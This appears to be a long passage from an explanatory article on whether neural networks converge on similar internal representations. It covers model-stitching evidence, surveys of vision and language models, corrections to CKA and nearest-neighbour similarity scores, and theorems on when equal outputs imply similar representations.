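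In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for particular meanings tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. One feature that turned off an attention head (a component that looks back at earlier tokens) in GPT-2 small did the same in GPT-2 medium, where it also turned on another head.

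Some probes and directions also transfer between model families. Kim and colleagues trained one set of probes on four models together to detect properties such as toxicity and refusal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.97 on those models and 0.96 on OLMo 2, which was not used to train them. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) reports that directions for step-by-step reasoning, taken from Qwen1.5 models, worked about as well in other families as within their own.

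Chen and colleagues trained their maps on ordinary text without concept labels, so the probes' success could not have come from the maps learning the concepts from labels, as a label-trained stitching layer can. But a probe that works in two models may still detect different cues in each, just as a probe that seems to detect dogs may only detect fur. Success with one tool also doesn't guarantee success with another. Kim and colleagues' shared probe scored 0.97 for sentiment on OLMo 2. But when they passed OLMo 2's activations to a tool built for Qwen2.5 that describes activations in words, a classifier recognised only 6% of the sentiment examples from the descriptions.

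## Surveys of many trained models

Few stitching experiments join two weak networks, so stitching provides little evidence on whether weak networks resemble one another. Morcos and colleagues compared small groups of weak and good networks that they had trained themselves. Later researchers used large numbers of existing models, which gave them more variety but no control over how the models differed.

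### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on the 19 classification tasks in the VTAB benchmark. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the model's representation, using at most 10,000 images. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78.

They then grouped the models by how many tasks each solved and averaged the mutual nearest-neighbour score, computed on scene photographs from Places, over the pairs in each group. Groups that solved more tasks had higher average scores. On a map that placed similar models close together, the strong models formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were scattered.

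This is evidence that weak networks differ from one another and that similarity grows with performance. It is not evidence for or against the "more is better" claim, because the score is symmetric.

Part of the pattern follows from grouping the models by how many tasks they solve. Two models that each solve 17 of the 19 tasks must share at least 15, while two that each solve three may share none. The weak models could differ more because they could be good at different tasks. This fits Diamond's principle about domesticated animals, that success requires meeting many conditions at once.

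### Which models were weak

The kinds of model in the survey matter too, because a collection of untrained or oddly trained models could produce the same pattern.

| Number | Design | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Vision transformers, from tiny to giant | Photographs, with labels, with captions or with neither |
| 11 | ResNet-50 | 9 on synthetic images, 1 on ImageNet, 1 on Places |
| 49 | ResNet-18 | 47 on various "realistic and synthetic" datasets, 1 on part of ImageNet, 1 on Places |
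| 1 | ResNet-50 | None |

A single untrained model can't explain the result, but differences in training data might. Of the 78 models, 56 were trained on images from two collections of datasets, one synthetic and the other partly synthetic, and each of the 56 used a different dataset. Huh and colleagues don't say which models fell into which group. If the weak groups consisted mostly of these 56, the weak models may have differed because they had learned from different images. Training on artificial patterns also does little to determine how a network arranges photographs of kitchens and beaches. The strong groups probably contained most of the transformers, which share a general design and learned from large collections of photographs.

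Design doesn't explain why weak models would scatter, though. The 49 ResNet-18s shared a design and a training objective, which should have made them more alike, while the transformers had several different objectives.

The survey therefore supports the conclusion that models useful for many tasks resemble one another even when their training objectives differ, while models trained on very different and often artificial images do not. The more-is-better experiments used a different kind of weak network, such as a ResNet-18 trained on 5,000 ordinary photographs instead of 25,000. It is still unclear whether networks like that differ from one another more than good ones do.

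### From similar networks to a model of reality

The Anna Karenina claim is only that successful networks end up alike. Huh and colleagues used this survey and other evidence to propose a more specific claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks are converging on a statistical model of the events in the world that produce pictures, text and other data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of an apple and a sentence about it would be two shadows of the same object.

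If the hypothesis is right, models should become more alike even when one was trained only on pictures and the other only on text. Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether a picture's nearest neighbours were the same items as its caption's nearest neighbours. For each pair of models, they used the two layers that matched best.

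Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. The scores reached 0.16 out of 1, which is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance but means the models still disagreed on more than eight of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. Some of the gap comes from the captions, which leave out much of what is in the picture. In a separate test, longer and more detailed captions gave higher scores.

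In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that separately trained models share a structure but reject the Platonic interpretation. They argue that the structure could come from the training algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people produced all of the data. The Anna Karenina claim doesn't depend on why the networks are alike, so their objection doesn't affect it.

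### Similarity that arises by chance

Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend towards greater similarity among stronger models when they measured it with CKA, but they also report that most similarity scores ranked pairs of the 78 vision models in much the same order. Both findings can be true because scores can rank the 3,003 pairs in broadly the same order and still differ in how much similarity increases from the weakest group of models to the strongest. When they compared language models with vision models, the trend became clearer as they restricted a version of CKA to closer neighbours.

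CKA can also make large models look more alike than they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the CKA score for unrelated representations rises with their width, the number of neurons in the layer.

Suppose two networks each output 1,000 random numbers for each of 1,000 pictures. The numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the networks have nothing in common. CKA compares two tables, one per network, with an entry for every pair of pictures:

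- On the diagonal, where each picture is paired with itself, an entry is the sum of 1,000 squares, or about 1,000.
- Everywhere else, an entry is the sum of 1,000 products, some positive and some negative. They mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of about 32.

Each table has 1,000 diagonal entries, and their squares add up to about a billion. It also has nearly a million small entries, whose squares add up to about another billion. When CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, the diagonals again contribute a billion. The small entries contribute almost nothing, because those in one table are unrelated to those in the other. The score is therefore about

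$$\frac{10^9}{10^9 + 10^9} = 0.5.$$

For noise of width $d$ and $n$ pictures, the same calculation gives a score of $d/(n+d)$. The score would fall to 0.09 with 10,000 pictures instead of 1,000, and rise to 0.89 with 8,000 neurons and 1,000 pictures. When $d$ is much smaller than $n$, the score is close to $d/n$, the order of magnitude that Gröger and colleagues derived.

Width also inflates the score when two representations have something in common. In a simple model that Gröger and colleagues analysed, two representations with a true CKA of 0.25 would score about 0.63 if the width equalled the number of pictures. The score approaches 1 as the width grows further.

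The neighbour score hardly has this problem. If two networks are unrelated, each of a picture's $k$ neighbours in one network has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of also being among its $k$ neighbours in the other. The average score by chance is therefore $k/(n-1)$ at any width, so width alone can't explain the pattern among the 78 vision models.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance results will usually be higher than the highest of 144. Large models tend to be both wide and deep, so the effects of width and depth can both look like convergence.

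Some of the similarity between wide models may be real. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that trained representations are far from random noise. A wider layer has more room to store different features in nearly perpendicular directions, which reduces interference between them. Two wide models could then represent more accurately which attributes the inputs share, and so agree more closely.

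### Shuffling the pictures

To separate real similarity from chance, Gröger and colleagues recalculate the score after shuffling one model's inputs and keeping the other's in order, so that a picture of a dog might be matched with a caption about a bridge. Shuffling removes any correspondence between the two models but doesn't change their representations, so any effect of the representations' width remains.

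They repeat this several hundred times and find a threshold $\tau$ that the score exceeds by chance no more than about 5% of the time. If $s$ is the original score, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the highest score again, so the threshold also accounts for the search over pairs.

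Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs, each with one language model and one vision model, using the same Wikipedia captions. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision models.

| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, version already adjusted for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
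| Neighbour score, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in CKA largely disappeared, while the trend in the neighbour score hardly changed. All 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance, even by the global measures, so the models shared some large-scale structure, but there was little sign that better models shared more of it.

The correlation of 0.86 before correction can be compatible with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues reported for CKA, because correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much it rises.

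The models represented the same items as neighbours, but at different distances from each other. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because two representations with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. They found a similar pattern between language models and models trained on video.

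Morcos and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and similarity in networks of increasing width. Chance also inflates their similarity measure when the number of neurons approaches the number of inputs, so the correlation could be partly an artefact unless they used many more inputs than neurons.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Unlike the neighbour score, CKA counts distant pairs and depends on exactly how similar each pair is. Either difference could explain why the correction affected one score and not the other.

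*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate a score's coverage of the whole dataset from its use of distances, with a score that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances. The score is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or through a chain. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

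This score, like the neighbour score, generally rose with model size on the same 204 pairs and with the same correction. You et al. concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then reduced the credit for a shared link if the two models disagreed about its length, after putting both models' distances on a common scale. The credit was

$$w = e^{-|\log(a/b)|/\tau},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two lengths and $\tau$ sets the tolerance (it is unrelated to the threshold above). If the lengths differ by 10%, the credit is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost zero at $\tau = 0.01$. They did the same for shared neighbours.

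At $\tau = 0.1$, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for tree links. Some fall was inevitable, since a stricter rule can only reduce the credit. The increase with model size also flattened out for both, which is more informative. You et al. take this to mean that larger models agree more about which items are related, at both scales, but that the evidence for growing agreement about distances is much weaker.

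### Did the correction remove a real trend?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of both conclusions. They treat each way of measuring similarity as a test that a pair of models can pass or fail. The tests form a lattice, a mathematical ordering in which some tests are stricter than others and some can't be ranked by strictness. According to their Lattice Representation Hypothesis, the set of tests two models pass describes what they share, and studies reach conflicting conclusions because they use different tests.

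For example, if every distance in one model is the square of the corresponding distance in another, the order of the distances is the same. The two models then have identical neighbours and spanning trees, but their CKA can be below 1. Shi and colleagues point to a possible case in chemistry. One study found strong agreement between models of atomic forces when it averaged their features over each whole structure, while another found almost no overlap when it compared single atoms.

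Shi and colleagues also question how much the spanning tree adds to the neighbour score. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and in their measurements these links made up about 88% of those that two models shared. The remaining links, which reflect larger-scale structure, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs. The claim of global convergence requires this match to improve with model size, but they could not establish that it did.

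They reply to Gröger and colleagues that the chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer, because it depends on how many independent directions the activations fill. When researchers correct the highest score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level determine the threshold, and these may not be the layers where the two models really match.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a trend. Suppose a small language model's best layer scores 0.40 against a vision model, a large one's best layer scores 0.50, and chance would give 0.05 at both layers. At other layers, chance reaches as high as 0.10 in the small model and 0.35 in the large one. Using these highest chance levels as thresholds gives corrected scores of 0.33 for the small model and 0.23 for the large one. Correcting each best layer by its own chance level would instead give 0.37 and 0.47.

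Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and CKA, using the highest score over all layers.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After the correction, the CKA trend remained only in Pythia, where the original score rose faster than the highest chance level. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four model families. The disappearance of the CKA trend could therefore be an artifact of the correction, and they conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

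Their evidence also has gaps. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive if they corrected each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score. It still reversed, to −0.88, so the order of the two steps can't be the whole explanation.

The two groups also disagree about the version of CKA that already allows for chance. Gröger and colleagues found that correction eliminated its trend, while Shi and colleagues found that correction changed it by no more than 0.06. The results may differ because the first group pooled models from three families and the second looked at each family separately.

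### How the test set and preprocessing change the score

Even the neighbour score depends on how researchers process the activations. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large activations before comparing the language and vision models. With the cap, the neighbour score in the middle layers of BLOOMZ rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.84 after allowing for chance. When Shi and colleagues removed the cap, the correlation was −0.92. CKA reversed in the same way. The cap is reasonable because transformers are known to produce a few extremely large activations, but a trend that reverses without it is not very secure.

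The score also depends on the number of test pictures. When Shi and colleagues increased that number from 256 to 16,384 while still counting ten neighbours, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score went from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. With more pictures, the ten nearest are much closer to the original, so the test measures agreement about finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the scores stayed fairly stable.

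Pairs of Pythia models that had started from different random seeds kept nearly the same neighbour score as the test set grew, so they agreed on fine distinctions about as well as on coarse ones. For pairs of different vision models, the score fell moderately. The Pythia result fits the Anna Karenina claim in its easiest form, for networks that differ only in their random start, and is among the little evidence of this kind from language models.

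### What existing models can't settle

A survey that finds better models are more alike can't easily show why. The strongest models are usually also the largest, with the most training data and the most refined training methods. Developers copy successful designs from one another and train on overlapping data from the internet. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and the hardware available to them may also make models more alike. Two strong models could therefore be alike because they perform well, or because their developers built and trained them in similar ways to achieve that performance.

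When the same pair of models agrees more on some inputs than on others, the models' size and design can't explain the difference. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* measured how closely language models agreed with text embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for tasks such as search. The models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. Common words appear more often in training text, so the result suggests that more data makes representations more alike, although common words may also differ from rare ones in other ways.

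Shi and colleagues had more control because they trained new networks. They trained pairs of networks on images like those in CIFAR-10, using two training objectives that both teach a network to match related pictures. Even with 500,000 training images, all 64 pairs failed their test for shared neighbours. A difference in objective was enough to make these networks dissimilar by this test, whereas the strong models in the 78-model survey clustered together despite their different objectives. The two results are hard to compare directly because Shi and colleagues used a strict pass-or-fail test and the survey used an average score.

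Two networks can also have the same nearest neighbours without having interchangeable parts. Suppose one network arranges pictures along a straight line and another arranges them in the same order along a spiral whose turns are far apart. Each picture has the same nearest neighbours in both, so the neighbour score is 1. But a linear stitching layer can't turn a line into a spiral, so a receiver trained on the spiral might fail. Conversely, adding noise to a representation may change its nearest neighbours even when a stitching layer can filter the noise out.

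The survey and the stitching experiments therefore test different versions of the Anna Karenina claim. To connect them, researchers could stitch pairs from the weak groups of the 78 models and pairs from the strong groups, with self-stitch controls for both. If weak models are weak in different ways, and those differences affect what later layers can use, the weak pairs should have larger stitching penalties than the strong pairs.

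## Theoretical reasons for and against convergence

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data, so a theory of convergence has to explain why training would repeatedly find similar ones. Huh and colleagues offered three informal arguments for convergence. Others have proved narrower results about when networks must agree and when they need not.

### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

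One argument for convergence is that every task a network must perform rules out some representations. Fewer representations are good enough for ten tasks than for three of those ten, so networks that perform many tasks have less room to differ. More training data has a similar effect because each example adds a constraint.

This argument assumes that constraints on a network's answers also constrain its internals. That is only partly true, since reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the answers. The argument also assumes that the networks perform many tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that specialised systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have little in common. CIFAR-10 is also a narrow task, sorting small pictures into ten classes, so the argument gives little reason to expect the low penalties that Bansal and colleagues found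 on it. The argument allows weak networks to differ but doesn't require it, because training could reach the same solution every time even if many were possible.

The argument from capacity assumes that one representation is best for a given objective. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to come close to that representation, while two small networks may miss it in different ways. But two small networks of the same design can compute the same set of functions, so the argument gives no reason for them to differ from each other. The argument also doesn't apply to a large network that performs poorly because it was trained on too little data.

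Some evidence suggests that greater capacity makes networks more alike. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of five widths to classify points in a plane, with 20 random starts per width. They kept only the networks with over 90% accuracy, which limits how much differences in performance could explain the results, and the wider networks were still more alike.

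Larger networks can fit the same data in more ways, which by itself would make them differ more. The simplicity argument for convergence is that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks. This assumes that there is roughly one simplest solution and that it has only one internal form. The argument could also predict that weak networks are alike, contrary to Tolstoy's sentence, because the simplest solution with limited data is often a shortcut, and every weak network might find the same one. The BERT copies that relied on shared words seem to have done this, since their parts were interchangeable.

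### What training selects in a linear network

Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so it is possible to work out exactly which solutions training selects. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) analysed such networks in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, using an approximation of SGD. Because SGD takes steps of a finite size, it roughly minimises the loss plus a small penalty on the size of the gradient, which determines how each example changes the weights. Among solutions with equally low loss, SGD therefore drifts towards those with small gradients.

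Suppose a two-layer network has to output its two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, unchanged. Its middle layer could hold $(ax_1, bx_2)$ for any non-zero $a$ and $b$, as long as the last layer divides by $a$ and $b$ again. If the inputs are independent and the inputs and the noise in the labels all have a variance of 1, the average squared gradient is proportional to

$$a^2 + b^2 + \frac{1}{a^2} + \frac{1}{b^2}.$$

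This is 4 when $a = b = 1$ and about 11.1 when $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. SGD tends toward the even scaling, although both networks give the same answers. CKA between the two networks' middle layers is only 0.78, so this tendency makes separately trained networks more similar as measured by CKA.

Ziyin and Chuang prove that two such networks end up with the same representation at every pair of layers, apart from rotation and overall scale. The networks can differ in width, depth and starting weights, and one can receive a linearly transformed version of the other's inputs. Most lowest-loss solutions lack this property, but they all compute the same function and are equally good at the task, so none of the three arguments above explains the result. The theorem comes from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), in which two six-layer networks trained on differently transformed handwritten digits became aligned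 at every pair of layers.

The agreement breaks down in at least six situations:

- The training includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights.
- The steps are infinitely small, so the result depends on the starting weights.
- The networks learn from differently transformed labels.
- One network gets stuck at a worse solution.
- Each network's data contains features that the other's lacks.
- The shared solution is too sensitive to small changes in the weights for SGD to settle there.

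Weight decay is standard in many training recipes, and Huh and colleagues list it as a pressure towards simple solutions and hence towards convergence. Ziyin and Chuang's formula for weight decay only partly conflicts with this view. According to the formula, two networks with the same inputs and number of layers still agree at each depth, but they don't when their inputs differ, as with pictures and captions.

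Real networks do not fit the theorem well. It predicts that every layer matches every other layer, but CKA can usually distinguish a ResNet's layers by depth. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* makes the related objection that a network whose layers all match is equivalent to a network with one layer.

The theorem also explains more about CKA than about stitching. Any two linear networks that solve the same task perfectly can be stitched at any layer without a penalty, whichever solutions SGD found, because a linear map can always produce activations from which the receiver computes the correct output. In the example, the stitching layer only has to divide by 3.

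### When equal outputs force similar representations

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result for non-linear networks, including most language models and many classifiers. Let $f(x)$ be the network's last representation of input $x$, a list of $M$ numbers, and let $g(y)$ be the list of $M$ weights for answer $y$. The network's probability for that answer is

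$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Dividing the probabilities of two answers, $a$ and $b$, removes the sum:

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(a) - g(b)\big).$$

If another network, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives every answer the same probability, the left-hand side is the same for both. Now choose $M$ pairs of answers, and make the differences $g(a) - g(b)$ the columns of a matrix $L$ for one network and $L'$ for the other. Then $L^{\top}f(x) = L'^{\top}f'(x)$ for every input, and if $L$ and $L'$ are invertible,

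$$f(x) = (L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}f'(x).$$

A single matrix converts one network's representation into the other's for every input, as a linear stitching layer does. The networks can have different architectures, as long as their final representations have the same number of dimensions.

The matrices can only be invertible if there are at least $M + 1$ possible answers. GPT-2 meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand numbers in its representation. A standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 does not, because its representation has 512 numbers and there are only ten possible answers. Its probabilities determine at most nine combinations of those numbers, so two such networks could give identical answers while their representations differ in the other 503 directions. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the 2021 results on CIFAR-10. It also covers only the last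 representation, where successful stitching is least surprising.

The theorem requires only equal outputs, so even two weak networks must have linearly related representations if they make identical predictions. But as good networks approach the one correct set of probabilities, they also approach one another, while weak networks can be wrong in different ways. This would be a theoretical basis for both halves of Tolstoy's sentence if nearly equal outputs were enough. Roeder and colleagues did find that representations came closer to being linearly related with more data, larger networks and longer training.

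### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks can have almost the same outputs but very different representations. They measured the difference in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the usual training loss.

For example, suppose two networks classify a picture of a truck. The first gives "truck" a probability of 0.998, "ship" 0.0019 and "horse" 0.0001. The second swaps the probabilities for "ship" and "horse". The KL divergence is only about 0.005, because the outputs differ only on classes that both networks give very low probabilities. But the representation depends on the logarithms of the ratios between probabilities, and the two probabilities for "ship" differ by a factor of 19, so a difference in outputs that hardly affects the loss can reflect a large difference in geometry.

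The proof works for representations of any length, as long as there are more classes than dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, the classes can be clusters around a circle. A second network has the same clusters in a different order, with its output weights reordered to match. As the output weights grow, both networks become nearly certain of the same answers. In a simulation, the KL divergence between their outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between their representations, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

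A linear stitching layer could not join such a pair at the last layer without errors, because linear maps can stretch or flip the circle but can't put the clusters in an arbitrary new order. The "snowflakes" scenario is therefore possible in principle, even for networks with almost perfect scores.

The obstacle disappears when a representation has many more dimensions than there are classes. A linear map can then send each class average to its position in the receiver's representation, so reordering the clusters does not prevent stitching. The construction is less relevant to the usual CIFAR-10 networks than to language models, which have many more tokens than dimensions.

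Nielsen and colleagues found a similar reordering in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional last representation. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had nearly the same test loss, but their linear correlation was 0.55. This example only illustrates the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal.

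Stronger evidence comes from a follow-up on distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) trained some students to match the teacher's output probabilities by minimising the KL divergence, and others to match its logits, the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ that are converted into those probabilities. On an artificial task with seven classes, the teachers and both kinds of student had 99.9% accuracy, but the average correlation with the teacher's representation was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students.

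The difference also affected what linear probes could find. In an experiment with pictures of birds, the teacher's representation encoded 33 attributes, such as crest colour. Probes identified these attributes barely above chance in the KL students, but much more accurately in the logit students.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small enough difference in logits guarantees similar representations. A small KL divergence gives a guarantee only if no answer has a probability below some minimum $\tau$, and the guarantee is weak:

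$$\text{(logit distance)}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau} \times \text{KL}.$$

In the truck example, $\tau$ is 0.0001 and the squared logit distance is about 17, but the formula only guarantees that the distance is below about 18,000. Ordinary training minimises a KL-type loss, so a low loss alone doesn't ensure that good networks are alike.

### What success in both directions implies

The results so far concern structural similarity. For functional similarity, Almudévar and Ortega give a definition based on information. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two representations and $Y$ the correct label. They are functionally similar if

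$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(Z_1; Y \mid Z_2) = 0,$$

where $I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1)$ is the information that $Z_2$ gives about the label to someone who already knows $Z_1$. In other words, neither representation adds anything to the other for this task.

Their theorem assumes that the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of its own representation and that the stitching layer can be any function. Under these conditions, they state, $Z_1$ contains all the information about the label that $Z_2$ does if and only if stitching $Z_1$ into the receiver can match the receiver's own loss exactly. Functional similarity would then be the same as perfect stitching in both directions.

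One half of the theorem is correct. If the sender has all of the receiver's information about the label, some stitching layer can do at least as well as the receiver's own early layers. So if no stitching layer can, the sender lacks some of that information.

The other half needs a further condition. Suppose the label is yes or no, and each representation is a single guess that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Swapping one guess for the other leaves the loss unchanged in both directions, so stitching is perfect. But the two guesses together are more informative than either alone, because when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. Success in both directions therefore shows that two representations are equally useful to the receivers, but not that they contain the same information. DINOv2 and SigLIP2 may be a real example, since they stitched well in both orders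 but often erred on different pictures.

Successful stitching in one direction shows even less, because the sender may contain much that the receiver lacks. This limits what the 2021 ImageNet comparison shows, since the self-supervised networks were the senders and the network trained on labels was the receiver. The CIFAR-10 comparison with SimCLR is more informative because stitching worked in both directions.

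Stitching often succeeds in only one direction. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks, stitching each pair in both directions. The difference between the two directions was most often near zero, but it was large for many pairs.

### Bounds on the stitching penalty

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved that a close structural match limits the penalty. Let $\epsilon$ be the smallest average squared error with which a linear map can predict the receiver's activations from the sender's, as in direct matching. Let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which the receiver's later layers can magnify a difference in their input. If the loss is squared error, their bound is equivalent to

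$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(S;R) \le \left(\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(R)} + \kappa\sqrt{\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

With a receiver loss of 0.04, a matching error of 0.01 and $\kappa = 2$, the stitched loss is at most 0.16. But $\kappa$ can be very large in a deep network. If each of ten later layers can double a difference, $\kappa$ can reach 1,024, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Mai and colleagues saw small mismatches grow in this way.

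The guarantee works in only one direction, because a poor match doesn't rule out a good stitch. In Almudévar and Ortega's measurements, almost all pairs with very high structural similarity stitched well, but so did many with low similarity.

Insulla and colleagues also show that when only a linear calculation remains after the join, the best hybrid has the same loss as the sender with its own best linear output layer. This requires a receiver whose last layer can produce any combination of outputs, as a layer with 512 inputs and ten outputs normally can. If the sender's loss is 0.06 and the receiver's is 0.10, the penalty is −0.04, whatever features the two networks use. A better sender therefore always helps at the last join, so a gain there does not show that the networks are compatible.

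At earlier joins, if the sender's and receiver's representations are invertible linear functions of each other, every hybrid with that sender is equivalent to some hybrid of the receiver with itself, so a better sender can't beat the self-stitch control. The strictest version of the Anna Karenina claim, applied to a strong and a weak network, is therefore incompatible with the more-is-better claim.

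### Shared attributes with different amounts of noise

A looser version, in which the networks learn the same features with different accuracy, allows both claims to be true. The statistical model in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* has this form. Each network represents an input as

$$f(X) = A\,(Z \odot M) + \eta.$$

Here $Z$ is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the input has, such as "furry" or "has wheels", and is the same for every network. The list $M$ gives the weight a particular network puts on each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of $A$ are the directions in which the network stores the attributes, and $\eta$ is noise.

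The similarity of two inputs is then mainly the weighted number of attributes they share, plus errors from noise and from overlap between the stored directions. The model's main theorem is that when both errors are small, inputs that share enough attributes are close together in every network. Distances can still differ between networks, because the networks weight the attributes differently. This would explain why surveys find clearer convergence in nearest neighbours than in CKA.

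The model also explains why weak networks would differ. Networks trained on little data have more noise, and if that noise varies between training runs, it makes the networks diverge. The agreement between language models on common and rare words is consistent with noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that appears four times as often would have half the noise. A better sender would supply a less noisy version of the attributes the receiver already uses, much as Bansal and colleagues suggested.

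However, the model assumes that all networks represent the same attributes, which is most of what the Anna Karenina claim has to establish. It doesn't explain why a network would learn "has wheels" rather than "is on a road" if both predicted the label equally well.

### Why neither claim implies the other

An invented task with four equally common classes shows that each claim can be true without the other. The classes are cats (small animals), horses (large animals), cars (small vehicles) and trucks (large vehicles). A network that detects both kind (animal or vehicle) and size can classify every picture correctly.

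Suppose all good networks represent exactly these two features, and so does a weak network whose later layers classify every truck as a car. The weak network is right 75% of the time. Replacing its early layers with a good network's doesn't change its accuracy, because its later layers never output "truck". So networks can represent the same features without a better network's early layers improving a weaker one.

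Now suppose the networks are different. The kind network detects only kind, and labels all animals "cat" and all vehicles "car". The size network detects only size, and labels small things "cat" and large things "horse". Each is right half the time. A third, scrambled network has later layers that could use both features, but its early layers produce only noise, so it is right 25% of the time. The table gives the best possible accuracy of each hybrid in per cent.

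| Sender | Receiver | Hybrid | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind network | Scrambled network | 50 | 25 |
| Size network | Scrambled network | 50 | 25 |
| Kind network | Size network | 25 | 50 |
| Size network | Kind network | 25 | 50 |

Both better networks improve the scrambled one, although they share no features and neither can use the other's early layers. An experiment with only the scrambled network as the receiver would support the more-is-better claim without showing whether the better networks were alike.
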